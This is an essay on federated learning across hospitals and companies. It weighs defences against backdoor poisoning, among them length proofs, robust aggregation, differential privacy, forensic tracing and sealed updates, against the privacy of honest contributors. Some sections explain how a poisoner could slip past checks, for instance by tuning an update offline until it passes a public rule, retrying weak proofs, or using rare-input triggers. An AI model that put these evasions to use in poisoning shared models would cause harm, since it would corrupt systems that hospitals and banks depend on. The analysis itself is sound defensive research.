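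RoFL can save time by checking a random selection of parameters, which the coordinator picks after the hospital has committed to all of them. This works only for limits on individual parameters. If at least 0.5% of the parameters are too large, checking about 3,700 of 262,000 has a one in a hundred million chance of missing the violation. But a poisoner that exceeds the limit in a single parameter escapes detection 98.6% of the time (own arithmetic). Lycklama and colleagues think an attack that changes so little would have to be extremely sophisticated. Bell and colleagues object to random checks of this kind because a large change to one or a few parameters can corrupt a model.

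### Backdoors within the limit

A short update can still be malicious. Lycklama and colleagues tested how well a limit on update length works against backdoors, using handwritten digits with 30 contributors per round and CIFAR-10 with 40. They compared backdoors that affect common inputs, such as one that makes the model classify ordinary 7s as 1s, with backdoors that affect rare inputs, such as one that does the same to European-style 7s.

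A single attacker could plant a backdoor in one round through model replacement, multiplying its update by 30 on the digits or by 100 on CIFAR-10. A fixed limit on the update's length stopped this, even when the attacker knew the limit and adapted to it.

An attacker that took part in every round was harder to stop. The table shows how often the backdoor worked with one attacker per round. For the last two rows, the limit was 1.5 times the median update length.

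| Target | Length limit | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | None | Over 95% | Over 80% |
| Common | 1.5 times the median | Under 10% | Under 10% |
| Rare | 1.5 times the median | 50% after 75 rounds | 50% after 500 rounds |

The difference arises because honest contributors keep correcting the model on common inputs but have few or no examples of the rare ones. Suppose one of twenty hospitals sends an update of the maximum length each round, in a direction that no honest hospital's data opposes. The model then moves 0.075 of a typical update in that direction each round, or 7.5 typical updates after 100 rounds (own arithmetic).

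The white speck turns a common input, the tumour slide, into a rare one. When Lycklama and colleagues added an artificial pattern to common inputs, the backdoor's accuracy rose by more than 85% on the digits and 25% on CIFAR-10, despite the limit. They don't consider this a serious problem for large systems, where an attacker would need to control more than 1% of the devices to take part consistently, but hospital 7 already takes part in every round.

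Protection for common inputs also weakens as attackers make up more of each round. On the digits, the backdoor almost never worked when attackers made up 6.6% of each round, but it worked more than half the time when they made up 26.7%. At that higher share, training on poisoned data did nearly as well as manipulating the update.

A stricter rule might catch more. For example, EIFFeL can check whether an update points in a similar direction to one that the coordinator computed from clean public data. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested four rules against seven attacks, and in most cases the rules worked about as well on hidden updates as on visible ones. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by about 7% because they compressed the updates from 273,000 numbers to 10,000 to save time. Their two backdoors made the model read sevens as ones and green cars as birds. Both have common targets, so these tests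 provide little evidence about backdoors with artificial triggers.

When the rule is public, Hospital 7 can run the check on its own computer and adjust its update until it passes, and better cryptography cannot prevent this. A competent poisoner would therefore rarely send an update that fails, so a failed proof is more likely to come from a careless attacker or a software fault.

Nguyen and Thai's method comes closer to checking what the update does. The contributor tests its model on a validation set, removes the least active neuron and tests the model again. The model passes if its accuracy drops by more than a set amount. The idea is that backdoors often use neurons that are inactive on ordinary inputs, so a model that loses accuracy without its least active neuron should have no backdoor. But many honest models have spare neurons and could fail, and a poisoner could try to build its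 backdoor from neurons that ordinary inputs also use.

Their proof also has a high error rate. With the seven-minute proof in the table, there is a 3% chance that the coordinator accepts a false proof. Since contributors produce these proofs alone, a poisoner could keep trying until one worked, which would take about 33 attempts, or four hours (own arithmetic).

### Comparing updates without showing them

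A poisoner can't check its update in advance against a rule that depends on everyone else's updates, such as Multi-Krum. For each update, Multi-Krum adds up the squared distances to the other updates, leaving out the farthest ones to allow for attackers. It then averages the updates with the lowest totals.

BREA is a system that applies multi-Krum to hidden updates. As in EIFFeL, contributors hold shares of each other's updates. They use these shares to compute the distance between every pair of updates. The coordinator learns the distances and decides which updates to keep. For 1,000 parameters, one round takes about 12 seconds with 100 contributors and over three minutes with 250 (calculated here from Roy Chowdhury and colleagues' comparison of BREA with EIFFeL).

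Unlike a secure sum, this method singles out individual contributors, because the coordinator knows whose updates it has excluded. But an excluded hospital may simply have unusual patients. Suppose six hospitals each send an update with two parameters, and the rule allows for one attacker, so it considers each update's three nearest neighbours.

| Hospital | Update | Total squared distance to the nearest three |
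|---|---|---|
| Adult hospital 1 | (1, 0) | 0.12 |
| Adult hospital 2 | (1.2, 0) | 0.25 |
| Adult hospital 3 | (1, 0.2) | 0.20 |
| Adult hospital 4 | (0.8, 0) | 0.25 |
| Poisoner | (1, −0.3) | 0.35 |
| Children's hospital | (0, 1) | 5.28 |

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a rule that drops one update would drop the children's hospital's update and keep the poisoner's. Rules of this kind also did badly in Jia and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10.

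The distances also reveal more than they seem to. Suppose the coordinator controls two contributors and has them send v and −v. If Hospital 7's update is g, its distances to these two satisfy

‖g + v‖² − ‖g − v‖² = 4 g · v.

The coordinator can therefore learn the dot product of Hospital 7's update with any v it chooses. An influence score is one such dot product. If the slide with the speck turned up during training, the coordinator could use the gradient of the slide's loss as v and get Hospital 7's score for that round. With a different v, it could look for signs that the hospital holds a particular patient's scan (own working).

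The geometric median, the alternative in the FedGT tests, reveals less because a common way to find it needs only sums. The coordinator sends out a first estimate, each contributor weights its update by 1 divided by its distance from the estimate, and the weighted average becomes the next estimate. Every update pulls on the final estimate with equal strength, however far away it is, so multiplying an update by 20 gains little. But contributors calculate their own weights, so a poisoner could claim a larger weight unless it had to prove its calculation.

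The method still does not identify any contributor. It also reduces the influence of honest hospitals with unusual data, and it did little against the attack on skin images, where contributors' data differed.

### Noise makes poison harder to filter

Hospitals could avoid cryptography by adding enough noise locally to protect their updates before sending them to the coordinator. The coordinator could then compare the noisy updates directly, but Li and colleagues tested filters and found that the noise also hides poison from such comparisons.

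No other way of combining the messages can fully solve this. Consider only the direction in which the backdoor pushes. Honest messages have noise with standard deviation τ in this direction, and each message has a probability β of coming from a poisoner. Compare a case where every honest update equals −s/2 in this direction with a case where every one equals +s/2. The two bell curves of honest messages overlap. Poisoners can send messages that fill in the differences, so that the coordinator sees the same overall distribution in both cases. This is possible whenever

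2Φ(s/(2τ)) − 1 ≤ β/(1 − β).

The left side measures how much the two bell curves differ, and the right side measures how much difference the poisoners can cover up. Since the coordinator can't tell the cases apart, its estimate must be wrong by at least s/2 in one of them. For small β, this gives

error ≥ about 1.25 · β · τ = 2.5 · β · C/μ,

where μ = 2C/τ is the signal strength of one message, so a smaller μ means more privacy (own derivation). At a given level of privacy, the unavoidable error grows with the share of poisoners. Cheu and colleagues' limits for surveys with local noise follow the same pattern.

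If no honest update is longer than C, the error is at least 0.66C with τ = 10C and β = 5%. Adding participants does not reduce this error if 5% of them are still malicious. With 10,000 phones, the random noise in the average falls to 0.1C, but the malicious phones can still cause an error of 0.66C.

Combining length proofs with secure aggregation avoids much of this conflict, because it hides individual updates without adding noise to each one. If every update has a length of at most C, a malicious 5% of contributors can move the average by at most 0.1C (own arithmetic). The coordinator can then add noise to the sum to protect the published model. That noise still reduces accuracy, but the poisoners don't control it.

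This works less well if the hospitals don't trust the coordinator to add the noise and each adds its own share. An honest message then consists almost entirely of noise, so a length limit loose enough to accept it would hardly restrict a poisoner. Each hospital would have to prove that its update was short before it added noise, and separately prove that it had generated the noise correctly.

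## Can an investigation name a culprit and still protect the innocent?

Length checks and filters let some backdoors through, so a consortium may still have to investigate. If somebody kept every update and the investigator is allowed to read them all, she may be able to identify the poisoner almost with certainty. But her verdict is computed from private data, and everyone who hears it learns something about that data.

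Suppose the investigation had to protect every hospital equally, with a whole hospital as the privacy unit. Then

Pr[7 is named, given that it is guilty] ≤ e^ε · Pr[7 is named, given that it is innocent] + δ.

The earlier limit on the evidence in a model also applies to an investigator who has seen everything. For her to name a guilty hospital 99% of the time and an innocent one 1% of the time, ε must be at least ln 99, about 4.6, when δ = 0. If she lowers the false accusation rate to 0.05% because there are twenty suspects, ε must be at least about 7.6 (own arithmetic).

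Asif, Papakonstantinou and Vaidya (2019), in *How to Accurately and Privately Identify Anomalies*, prove a similar limit for any yes-or-no question whose true answer changes when one record changes. A differentially private procedure with δ = 0 must give the wrong answer with probability at least 1/(1 + e^ε) in at least one of the two cases. Suppose it wrongly returns "guilty" with probability a and wrongly returns "innocent" with probability b. Privacy requires 1 − b ≤ e^ε · a, which is impossible if both a and b are below 1/(1 + e^ε). The minimum error is 27% at ε = 1 and 47.5% at ε = 0.1, close to the 50% error of a coin toss.

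Reliably naming a culprit therefore requires weaker protection for the accused hospital, but not for the others. The consortium can drop the differential privacy inequality for changes in Hospital 7's data and still require that the verdict on Hospital 7 hardly depends on what any honest hospital contributed.

### What a verdict reveals about the others

FLForensics does not meet that second demand, because it compares each suspect with a threshold computed from all the suspects. In this invented example, each hospital stands for a group. As before, s measures the push towards "normal lining" on the slide with the speck, and s′ measures the same push on a picture without the trigger.

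| Hospital | s | s′ | s′/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoner | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Hospital 3 (honest) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| Screening hospital (honest) | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.67 |

The threshold is 1.4/2.0 = 0.70, so the method flags the poisoner and Hospital 3. If the screening hospital had few normal slides and a negative s, it would drop out of the calculation, the threshold would fall to 0.4/1.4 = 0.29, and Hospital 3 would not be flagged. Hospital 3 can work out its own scores from the updates it sent and the models it received, so when it learns that it is under suspicion, it can infer that some other hospital probably has many normal slides. A threshold fixed in advance, say at 0.5, would remove this leak, although the scores would still depend on models that every hospital helped to train.

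Publishing the scores would reveal much more, including which hospitals see mostly healthy patients, because honest hospitals with many examples of the target label have a high s and a high s′. Publishing s alone would also make these hospitals look guilty, because s does not separate them from poisoners, as Jia and colleagues found.

Even a correct verdict can expose an innocent person. The Pacific Standard article *Searching Private Data, and Ensuring It Stays Private* gives the example of a patient with a rare, stigmatised disease who has talked to an uncle who specialises in it and to a small-town doctor. If the police arrest both men for fraud related to the disease, neighbours may wonder what connects them and conclude that the patient is the link.

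### Protecting only the innocent

*Private algorithms for the protected in social network search* (Kearns, Roth and colleagues, 2016) addresses the problem in this example. It divides a population into targeted people, such as terrorists or carriers of a disease, and protected people, who are everyone else. The private data are each person's contacts. Nobody knows at the start who is targeted, but an investigator can spend resources to check whether a given person is.

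Protected differential privacy keeps the usual inequality but applies it to fewer pairs of networks. Two networks count as neighbours only if they have the same targeted people and differ in the contacts of one protected person. The definition does not guarantee privacy for who is targeted or for contacts between targeted people.

1. Start from one known target. Check that person's contacts, then the contacts of any new targets, until no unchecked contacts remain.
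2. Give everyone else a score for closeness to the known targets, such as the number of shared contacts, and add random noise to each score.
3. Check people in order of their noisy scores until a new target turns up, then return to step 1.

The noise has a scale of Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one protected person's contacts can change a targeted person's score. Step 1 needs no noise because it reports only targets who are in contact with targets already found. Step 3 can reach a new group through a protected person who links it to a group already found, like the patient in the example, and the noise hides that link. A search that finds k separate groups satisfies the definition with a total of (k − 1)ε, however many people it checks.

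Kearns and colleagues tested the search on networks of 235,710 film actors and 956,043 scientific authors, with simulated targets and ε = 0.05 for each new group. When one group of targets was much larger than the rest, the noisy search found almost as many targets as an exact one. The gap was wider with several medium-sized groups, and both searches found few targets when all the groups were small. The factor e^((k−1)ε), which limits how much a protected person's data can raise the probability of any outcome, stayed below 2, which corresponds to at most 14 groups (own arithmetic).

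The guarantee covers what outsiders can learn from the list of confirmed targets. Investigators still look into innocent people's affairs, which Kearns and colleagues call intrusion and treat as a separate harm. In the preprint *Privacy for the Protected (Only)* (2015), Kearns, Roth and colleagues point out that checking everybody would give perfect privacy in this sense, with ε = 0, because the search would not use the contacts at all. They reject this for large populations as too expensive and hard to defend, but it might be affordable with twenty hospitals. Auditors could search every archive for slides with added specks and report only the culprit, but they would see the records of nineteen innocent hospitals.

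Law, policy or choice determines which group is protected, and the check determines who belongs to it. Kearns and colleagues assume that the check is always correct and that nobody can observe it. But a hospital would notice auditors in its archive, and a poisoner could delete the altered slides before the auditors arrived. If investigators instead have to infer guilt from the updates, guilt is a function of the private data, and Kearns and colleagues leave that case open.

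### Letting the data decide who is protected

Asif and colleagues say that their definition, sensitive privacy, solves this open problem. They study anomalies, records that differ from the rest. Under a common rule, a record is anomalous if at most β records, including itself, lie within a distance r of it. A record is k-sensitive if adding or removing at most k records could make it normal. Sensitive privacy applies the usual differential privacy inequality to two databases only if they differ by one k-sensitive record.

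Clear anomalies lose much of their protection, but not all of it. If it takes a chain of d changes to get from one database to another, each adding or removing one sensitive record, the probability of any outcome can differ by a factor of at most e^(dε). The procedure that Asif and colleagues propose gives a wrong answer with probability

e^(−ε(λ−1))/(1 + e^ε),

where λ is a cautious count of the changes needed to reverse the true answer. When λ = 1, this equals the minimum error under differential privacy. Suppose twenty hospitals use β = 4 and k = 1, and one update has no others near it. Then λ = 4, so at ε = 1 the error is 1.3% instead of 27%. At ε = 0.1, it is still 35% (own arithmetic).

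Large data sets give much better results because β can be larger. On 284,807 credit-card transactions with ε = 0.1, the procedure's average error for randomly chosen values was around 10⁻²¹, compared with 47.5% under differential privacy. On 3,772 thyroid records, the procedure's average error was 8.7%. But when anomalies are rare, even a small error rate produces many false alarms. Only 20% of the flagged mammography records and 31% of the flagged thyroid records were true anomalies.

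A true anomaly here is any record that meets the rule with β and r, whether or not anyone did anything wrong. A children's hospital whose update has no near neighbours would therefore lose protection along with a lone poisoner. With β = 4, five poisoners that sent nearly identical updates would count as normal and keep their protection. Experts in the field set β and r, or an analyst estimates them from the data, and somebody has to choose k. Once these values are set, a record's protection depends on the other records, so the children's hospital could lose its protection simply because several similar hospitals left the consortium.

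*DPOAD* (2022) proposes a way to outsource anomaly detection. It describes some relaxation of differential privacy as inevitable for accurate detection and notes that earlier methods each defined their own relaxation. Its version gives the full privacy guarantee to a specified percentage of the data.

### Protecting people from confusion with their neighbours

*Enabling Humanitarian Applications with Targeted Differential Privacy* (Kohli and Blumenstock, 2024) uses "targeting" in a different sense, to mean choosing who receives aid or a loan. A data holder, such as a phone company, adds noise to its customers' data and gives the result to an official, who decides about each person. Each decision, like naming a culprit, has to depend heavily on one person's data.

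Each person's data are scaled to a length of at most 1, so any two people's data are at most 2 apart. Targeted differential privacy requires the usual inequality to hold only when one person's data change by a distance of at most B. With B = 2, this is ordinary differential privacy. With a smaller B, the official can't easily tell similar people apart but can distinguish very different ones.

Kohli and Blumenstock also prove how small B must be for accurate decisions. A change of length 2 takes 2/B steps of length B, and each step can multiply a probability by e^ε. To decide correctly 99% of the time, the product of these factors must reach about 99, as in the limit on naming a culprit. At ε = 1 that takes five steps, so B can be at most 0.4. At ε = 4 it takes two, so B can be at most 1. Keeping B within these limits is necessary for accuracy but does not guarantee it.

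In a simulation based on a cash-transfer programme in Togo, using ordinary differential privacy wrongly excluded about 115,000 more poor people than using the original data. With B = 0.25, the increase was only about 2,000. But protection against an attacker who tries to tell likely values from unlikely ones fell from 0.84 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the three attacks tested, this one is the closest to telling a guilty hospital from an innocent one. With data from a lender in Nigeria, B = 0.1 cut relative profit by 12% compared with no protection. The data holder and the programme's officials choose B, ε and δ together, and the people in the data have no say.

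None of these three works tests its definition on poisoning. The table gives my own reasoning about how each definition would probably treat three kinds of hospital if its records were model updates.

| Definition | Poisoner with an unusual update | Poisoner that imitates honest updates | Honest children's hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected differential privacy | Loses protection | Loses protection | Keeps protection |
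| Sensitive privacy | Loses most protection | Keeps protection | Loses most protection |
| Targeted differential privacy | Easy to tell from typical hospitals | Hard to tell from typical hospitals | Easy to tell from typical hospitals |

The definition in the first row depends entirely on assuming that a check never makes mistakes. The other two don't need that assumption, but they protect hospitals for being ordinary rather than for being innocent.

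### Opening one update and leaving the rest closed

A consortium could instead seal every update during training and open an update only after an agreed finding. The commitments from the previous section make this possible. The following design is an untested sketch.

1. In each round, every hospital signs a commitment to its update and proves that the secure sum includes the same update.
2. It encrypts the update, together with the random numbers used in the commitment, and deposits the result with the coordinator.
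3. It splits the decryption key into shares and gives one to each custodian. The custodians could be the twenty hospitals themselves. As in SecAgg, it takes t of them, a quorum, to rebuild the key.
4. If the consortium finds a backdoor and has grounds to suspect Hospital 7, a quorum releases its shares for the relevant rounds. The investigator decrypts the updates and checks them against the commitments.

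Hospital 7 could deposit a useless file or false shares. Preventing this would require the hospital to prove during training that the file and the shares are correct, which adds work to each round.

Opening Hospital 7's update leaves the other nineteen hidden in their sum. The investigator can still compare Hospital 7 with the rest, because influence scores add up if she does not rescale the updates. If the sum of all twenty updates scores 28 and Hospital 7 scores 9, the others average 1. But each further opening weakens the protection of the updates that remain. After eighteen openings, only two updates are still hidden in their sum, and opening one of them reveals the other without using its key. The consortium should therefore limit the number of openings per round in advance.

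Full opening can expose an innocent hospital's training images, since Lam and colleagues reconstructed such images from individual updates. The investigator often needs only a score, which the hospital can reveal without revealing the update. Take the earlier commitments with g = 2, h = 3 and a limit of 23, and suppose an update has two parameters. The hospital committed to 3 with r = 5, which gave 12, and to 4 with r = 2, which gave 6. The investigator wants the dot product of the update with (2, 1). The hospital answers 2·3 + 4 = 10 and combines its random numbers in the same way, giving 2·5 + 2 = 12. She checks that 12² · 6 and 2¹⁰ · 3¹² leave the same remainder, 13, when divided by 23 (own working).

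If the gradient of the slide's loss replaces (2, 1), the answer gives the influence score up to its sign and the step size. If the hospital refuses, the quorum can still open the whole update. The number of questions also needs a limit, because an investigator with enough different dot products could solve for every parameter. Only the investigator should receive the scores, since they reveal what kinds of patients a hospital sees.

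Any t custodians who collude can read every stored update, and they can do it on copies, so nobody else need find out. A larger t makes collusion harder but also makes it easier to block an investigation, since 20 − t + 1 refusals are enough. With t = 14, seven hospitals can stop an opening, so a coalition of seven poisoners could protect itself. With t = 8, thirteen would have to refuse, but eight colluding hospitals could read every update (own arithmetic). The consortium could also require an extra share from an outside body, such as a court, so that the hospitals could not open anything alone. Investigations would then fail if that body refused to cooperate or lost its share.

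### When the trigger is a mistake

An opening cannot be undone, so a false finding permanently exposes an innocent hospital. Ordinary model mistakes are far more common than planted backdoors, and Jia and colleagues' check wrongly attributed one in 50 of these mistakes to a backdoor. If pathologists reported 1,000 wrong labels and one came from a backdoor, about 20 ordinary mistakes would pass the check along with the real case. About 95% of investigations would therefore start from an ordinary mistake (own arithmetic). The check also uses every hospital's individual scores, so the consortium would have to open some protected information before running it.

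A better first step, which needs only the model, is to add the same speck to several hundred other tumour slides and count how many the model then calls normal. An ordinary mistake on one slide will rarely carry over to the others. But a positive result does not prove that anyone meant harm, because a scanner that leaves white specks on healthy slides can teach the model the same rule. The hospital with that scanner would have a high s and perhaps a low s′, just like a poisoner, and opening its updates might only strengthen the case against it.

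Somebody might also create a false trigger on purpose. Small, carefully chosen changes to a slide can make an honestly trained model mislabel it, so a rival who wanted to see Hospital 12's update could submit a slide designed to implicate that hospital. Jia and colleagues leave securing their method against such inputs to future work. A real attack can also implicate innocent hospitals. When the coordinator filtered updates with Flame during the edge attack on CIFAR-10, FLForensics named all 20 poisoners and eight of the 80 honest contributors. At that rate, if the consortium opened the updates of every hospital the method named, more than a quarter of those hospitals would be innocent.

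### The stored updates as a target

The main practical objection to storing updates, which Jia and colleagues concede, is that an intruder who breaks in after training can steal them. Storing them adds no danger from an intruder who controls the server before training starts, because that intruder can copy the updates as they arrive.

Encryption reduces the risk from a later break-in if the coordinator never holds the keys. A thief would then need both the encrypted files and t key shares from different custodians. Adding secure aggregation also helps against an intruder present from the start, because the server never receives a readable update. Saving fewer rounds further limits the damage.

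A deletion date limits how long the risk lasts. The custodians can delete their shares, so they don't have to trust the coordinator to erase its files. With twenty custodians and t = 14, the updates become unreadable once seven custodians have deleted their shares and all backups of them. With t = 8, thirteen must do so (own arithmetic). Deletion doesn't protect files that thieves or a dishonest quorum have already opened.

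Deleting the shares also makes tracing impossible. If the consortium deletes them after a year and the pathologist notices the speck in month thirteen, nobody can open the updates that might have proved Hospital 7's guilt or cleared Hospital 12.

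## Which combinations of privacy and traceability can a consortium choose?

Before training starts, a consortium has to settle most of what an investigator will be able to learn, because nobody can recover an update that the coordinator never stored. The table compares eight arrangements, assuming the investigator has already found the trigger. Here, r is the smallest number of updates that remain mixed together no matter how the coordinator combines the group sums.

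| Arrangement | What the coordinator sees | Strongest evidence against one contributor | Limit on one contributor's effect | What an honest contributor keeps after an investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored plain updates | Every update | Influence scores from every saved update | None, unless the coordinator clips | Its raw data, but not the privacy of its updates |
| Central noise, updates retained | Every update, before the noise | Influence scores, whatever ε is | Clipping, plus a strict limit if ε for a whole contributor is small | Its guarantee against people who see only the model |
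| Secure aggregation of everyone | One exact sum per round | None from the sums if everyone always takes part | None | Its update, hidden among everyone's |
| Secure aggregation in overlapping groups | One exact sum per group | The pattern of suspicious groups | None, until the coordinator removes a suspect | Its update, hidden among at least r |
| Secure aggregation with proofs | One exact sum, and whether each proof is valid | A failed proof, which a careful poisoner avoids | A maximum length per round | Everything except the fact that it passed |
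| Secure aggregation with commitments opened under conditions | One exact sum, and sealed updates | The contributor's own updates, checked against its commitments | None, unless it also proves their length | Everything, if nobody opens its updates |
| Secure aggregation with distributed noise | One noisy sum | Little, if ε for a whole contributor is small | Clipping, if contributors prove that they did it | Its hidden update and its formal guarantee |
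| Local noise | A noisy version of every update | A strong push, or a weaker one repeated over many rounds | Very little if a poisoner skips the noise | Its formal guarantee, even against the coordinator |

A consortium can combine several of these. For example, hospitals could prove that their updates have a small norm, deposit sealed copies and let the coordinator add noise to the sum. This requires extra computing in every round and a good deal of cryptographic software to maintain.

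### Twelve hospitals, one year later

Suppose twelve hospitals train a model with a million parameters for 300 rounds, all taking part in every round. A year after training ends, a pathologist finds that a white speck in an image makes the model classify tumours as normal. Hospital 7 planted this backdoor. Hospital 9 is an honest screening hospital with mostly healthy patients.

In all four arrangements below, the coordinator has kept the intermediate models, which take up 1.2 GB (own arithmetic). The investigator can date the attack from these models alone. She runs the slide through all 300 and might find that the wrong answer becomes likely from round 120. She can then ask each hospital who had access to its training computers that week.

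To go further, she needs influence scores. The table gives invented averages per round, where s is the push towards "normal lining" on the slide with the speck and s′ is the push on a picture without the speck. FLForensics uses the ratio of the two, but the difference is more convenient here because it can be added across hospitals.

| Hospital | s | s′ | s − s′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (poisoner) | 9 | 1 | 8 |
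| 9 (screening) | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Each of the other ten | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the coordinator used central noise and kept the updates, the investigator can calculate this table directly. Hospital 7 stands out regardless of the ε that the consortium advertised. She should still be careful, because nobody has tested FLForensics with a single poisoner among so few contributors. She must also process every hospital's updates to find one culprit.

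If secure aggregation covers all twelve hospitals, she gets only the totals, which are 28 for s and 20 for s′. The difference of 8 could come from any of the hospitals. She might ask each hospital to report its own difference. The eleven honest ones answer 0, and Hospital 7 lies and also answers 0. The answers add up to 0 instead of 8, which proves that at least one hospital lied but not which one (own working).

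Overlapping groups work better. Suppose the hospitals form a grid of three rows and four columns, and the coordinator gets a secure sum for each row and each column in every round.

| Group | s | s′ | s − s′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1: hospitals 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Row 2: hospitals 5, 6, 7, 8 | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Row 3: hospitals 9, 10, 11, 12 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Column 1: hospitals 1, 5, 9 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
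| Column 2: hospitals 2, 6, 10 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Column 3: hospitals 3, 7, 11 | 11 | 3 | 8 |
| Column 4: hospitals 4, 8, 12 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Based on s alone, two rows and two columns look suspicious, and they cross at hospitals 5, 7, 9 and 11. With the differences, only one row and one column look suspicious, and they cross at Hospital 7. Other explanations exist, but they require several hospitals to have large scores that happen to cancel out. No combination of these sums isolates fewer than three updates, so r = 3 (own working). This protection is weak if members of a group collude.

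If the hospitals deposited sealed updates, the investigator can first ask each one for its total difference over all 300 rounds, with a proof that the total matches its commitments. Eleven hospitals report something near zero, and Hospital 7 has to report about 2,400 or refuse. Either response gives the custodians a reason to open only Hospital 7's updates, so the honest hospitals each reveal just one number. This is the best outcome of the four, although the design is untested and can't distinguish a saboteur from a hospital with a faulty scanner.

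### What the hospitals had to decide before training

The consortium first has to choose a privacy unit. With only twelve hospitals, adding enough noise to hide a member's whole contribution would badly damage the model, so this consortium would probably protect single patient records instead. Record-level privacy also reduces the model's performance. In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE*, Roth, Tickoo and colleagues (2026) measured this loss for five simulated banks with 200,000 artificial transactions each. The shared model's F1 score was 0.920 without noise, and with record-level privacy it fell to 0.879 at ε = 10 and 0.791 at ε = 1. Record-level noise leaves a heavily poisoned contribution traceable if somebody keeps the updates.

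The consortium also has to design the groups before training. *FedGT* treats the list of groups like the model's architecture, fixed in advance and shared with the contributors. In the example above, the coordinator formed both rows and columns in every round. If it had alternated between them, Hospital 7 could have poisoned only in the row rounds, leaving four suspects.

Storage needs should be too small to affect the choice for a group this size. For a model with one million parameters, twelve sets of 300 updates at four bytes per parameter take up 14.4 GB before encryption (own arithmetic).

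A backdoor can be discovered at any time while the model is in use, so the retention period should be counted from the day the last hospital retires the model. Hospitals would also have to keep their own training images and random seeds for that long. An honest hospital under suspicion could then repeat a training round on its own premises, with an auditor watching, and show that it gets the update it committed to.

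Finally, the hospitals have to agree on how many custodians it takes to open an update and on what grounds they may open it. The agreement should define what counts as a finding, for example that the speck also changes the label on most other tumour slides.

### What the drug companies chose

MELLODY, a European project in which ten pharmaceutical companies trained models to predict how small molecules behave, faced many of these choices. The companies contributed results for about 20 million compounds, most of them unpatented trade secrets. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) describes the project's platform, which ran in production for three years.

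The companies used secure aggregation, but each added a second mask beyond the standard protocol. All ten companies shared this mask and the server did not know it, so only they could remove it and read the sum. They did this mainly because a risk analysis showed that an attacker who saw one company's update could tell with over 90% accuracy whether a given compound was in that company's data. They also considered differential privacy but rejected it because the loss of accuracy was unacceptable.

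All ten companies took part in every round as a deliberate privacy protection. Oldenhof and colleagues explain that a company that detects a competitor's compound in the combined update can't tell which competitor it belongs to, as long as no company joins or leaves. They suggest legal rules that would let companies join or leave only in groups. Having every company in every round would also hide which of the ten had submitted a poisoned contribution.

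The project largely set poisoning aside. Oldenhof and colleagues argue that a company has no real incentive to manipulate its data, because doing so may hurt its own model more than anyone else's. This argument is reasonable for general sabotage but weaker for a backdoor, which can leave ordinary accuracy almost unchanged. It also does not cover an intruder who has broken into a company's systems and has no use for the model. The platform's design might hinder a backdoor, because the companies shared only the lower part of the network and each trained its own private output layers on top. A poisoner therefore could not directly choose the labels that another company's model would give.

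MELLODDY relied instead on checking the software. An outside firm audited the platform, and at least three of the companies had to review every later change to the code for security problems. The platform also kept a record of tasks and permissions, which could show which program ran on which registered data set, but not whether the data were genuine.

A newer network in the same industry has published less about its protections. Apheris ran the project, and its *A new operational standard for industrial federation* describes how AbbVie, Johnson & Johnson, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda jointly trained OpenFold3, a model that predicts the structures of proteins and the molecules bound to them. All five companies took part in every round, mainly so that each would contribute equally. The platform combined their updates "in a privacy-preserving manner", but the account does not explain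 the method, mention any noise or state how long anyone kept the updates.

In an example from Apheris, each update is about 2 GB. At that size, 500 rounds with five companies would produce 5 TB (own arithmetic), so keeping sealed copies would be affordable even for a large model. With so few companies, overlapping groups would be much less useful, since groups of two or three hide very little. The network's next project, which Apheris lists as in progress, has only four companies.

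### What the banks chose

Banks have a more obvious reason to worry about backdoors. A criminal who could train a shared fraud model to approve payments with a particular pattern would profit directly, and would not care how accurate the model was for anyone else.

Roth's team, which included staff from J.P. Morgan, BNY and the Royal Bank of Canada, assumed that every participant was honest and did not test poisoning. In their proof of concept, each simulated bank added record-level noise during its own training. The team recommends that later work add secure aggregation "to address the honest-participant assumption". But secure aggregation alone would make a dishonest bank harder to find, so the banks would also need proofs or sealed updates.

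Swift, the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, planned to run a server inside trusted hardware and also use secure aggregation, so that the server could not tell which bank had contributed what (Dave and Santhanagopalan, 2024, *Google Cloud and Swift pioneer advanced AI and federated learning tech*). Swift (2025) reports that in trials with 13 banks, using ten million artificial transactions, the shared model caught known fraud twice as effectively as a model from a single bank. Neither source covers logs, deletion or what the banks would do about a poisoned model. Swift intends to use real transactions in the second phase, which would be a good time to decide these matters.

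Five banks in Singapore have begun pooling the transaction data itself to identify scams, according to PYMNTS's *Singapore Steps Up Use of AI to Combat Fraud* (2026). If the operator of such a pool labels each record with the bank that supplied it, an investigator can use tracing methods that need the whole training set, like the one Shan and colleagues developed. The banks give up much more privacy in exchange.

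### Google's move to trusted hardware

Google has moved training for Gboard from secure aggregation to trusted execution environments, which even their operator cannot access. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes the design, and *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports on its use for Gboard.

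1. Google publishes an access policy in a public log that nobody can edit afterwards. The policy lists the exact programs that may process the data.
2. A phone checks the policy and the software that manages the keys. It then encrypts its training data, ties the data to the policy and uploads them.
3. The key manager, which itself runs in trusted hardware, releases the decryption key only to a program on the list.
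4. That program trains the model, adds central noise and releases the result.

Google made the change partly so that outsiders could verify what happens on the server and phones would no longer have to be online at the same moment, as *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) explains. The new system also used more of the available phones. For one Japanese model, it collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days, while the old system had included 8.5 million phones after 38 days. An English model kept its usability while its privacy loss fell from ρ = 0.641 to 0.215. By the formula for Gaussian noise, that lowers the maximum chance of detecting one phone's participation from about 12% to 4.7%, at a false alarm rate of 1% (own arithmetic). Google already used the same hardware for statistics about how people use AI features, as Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Toward provably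 private analytics and insights into GenAI use*.

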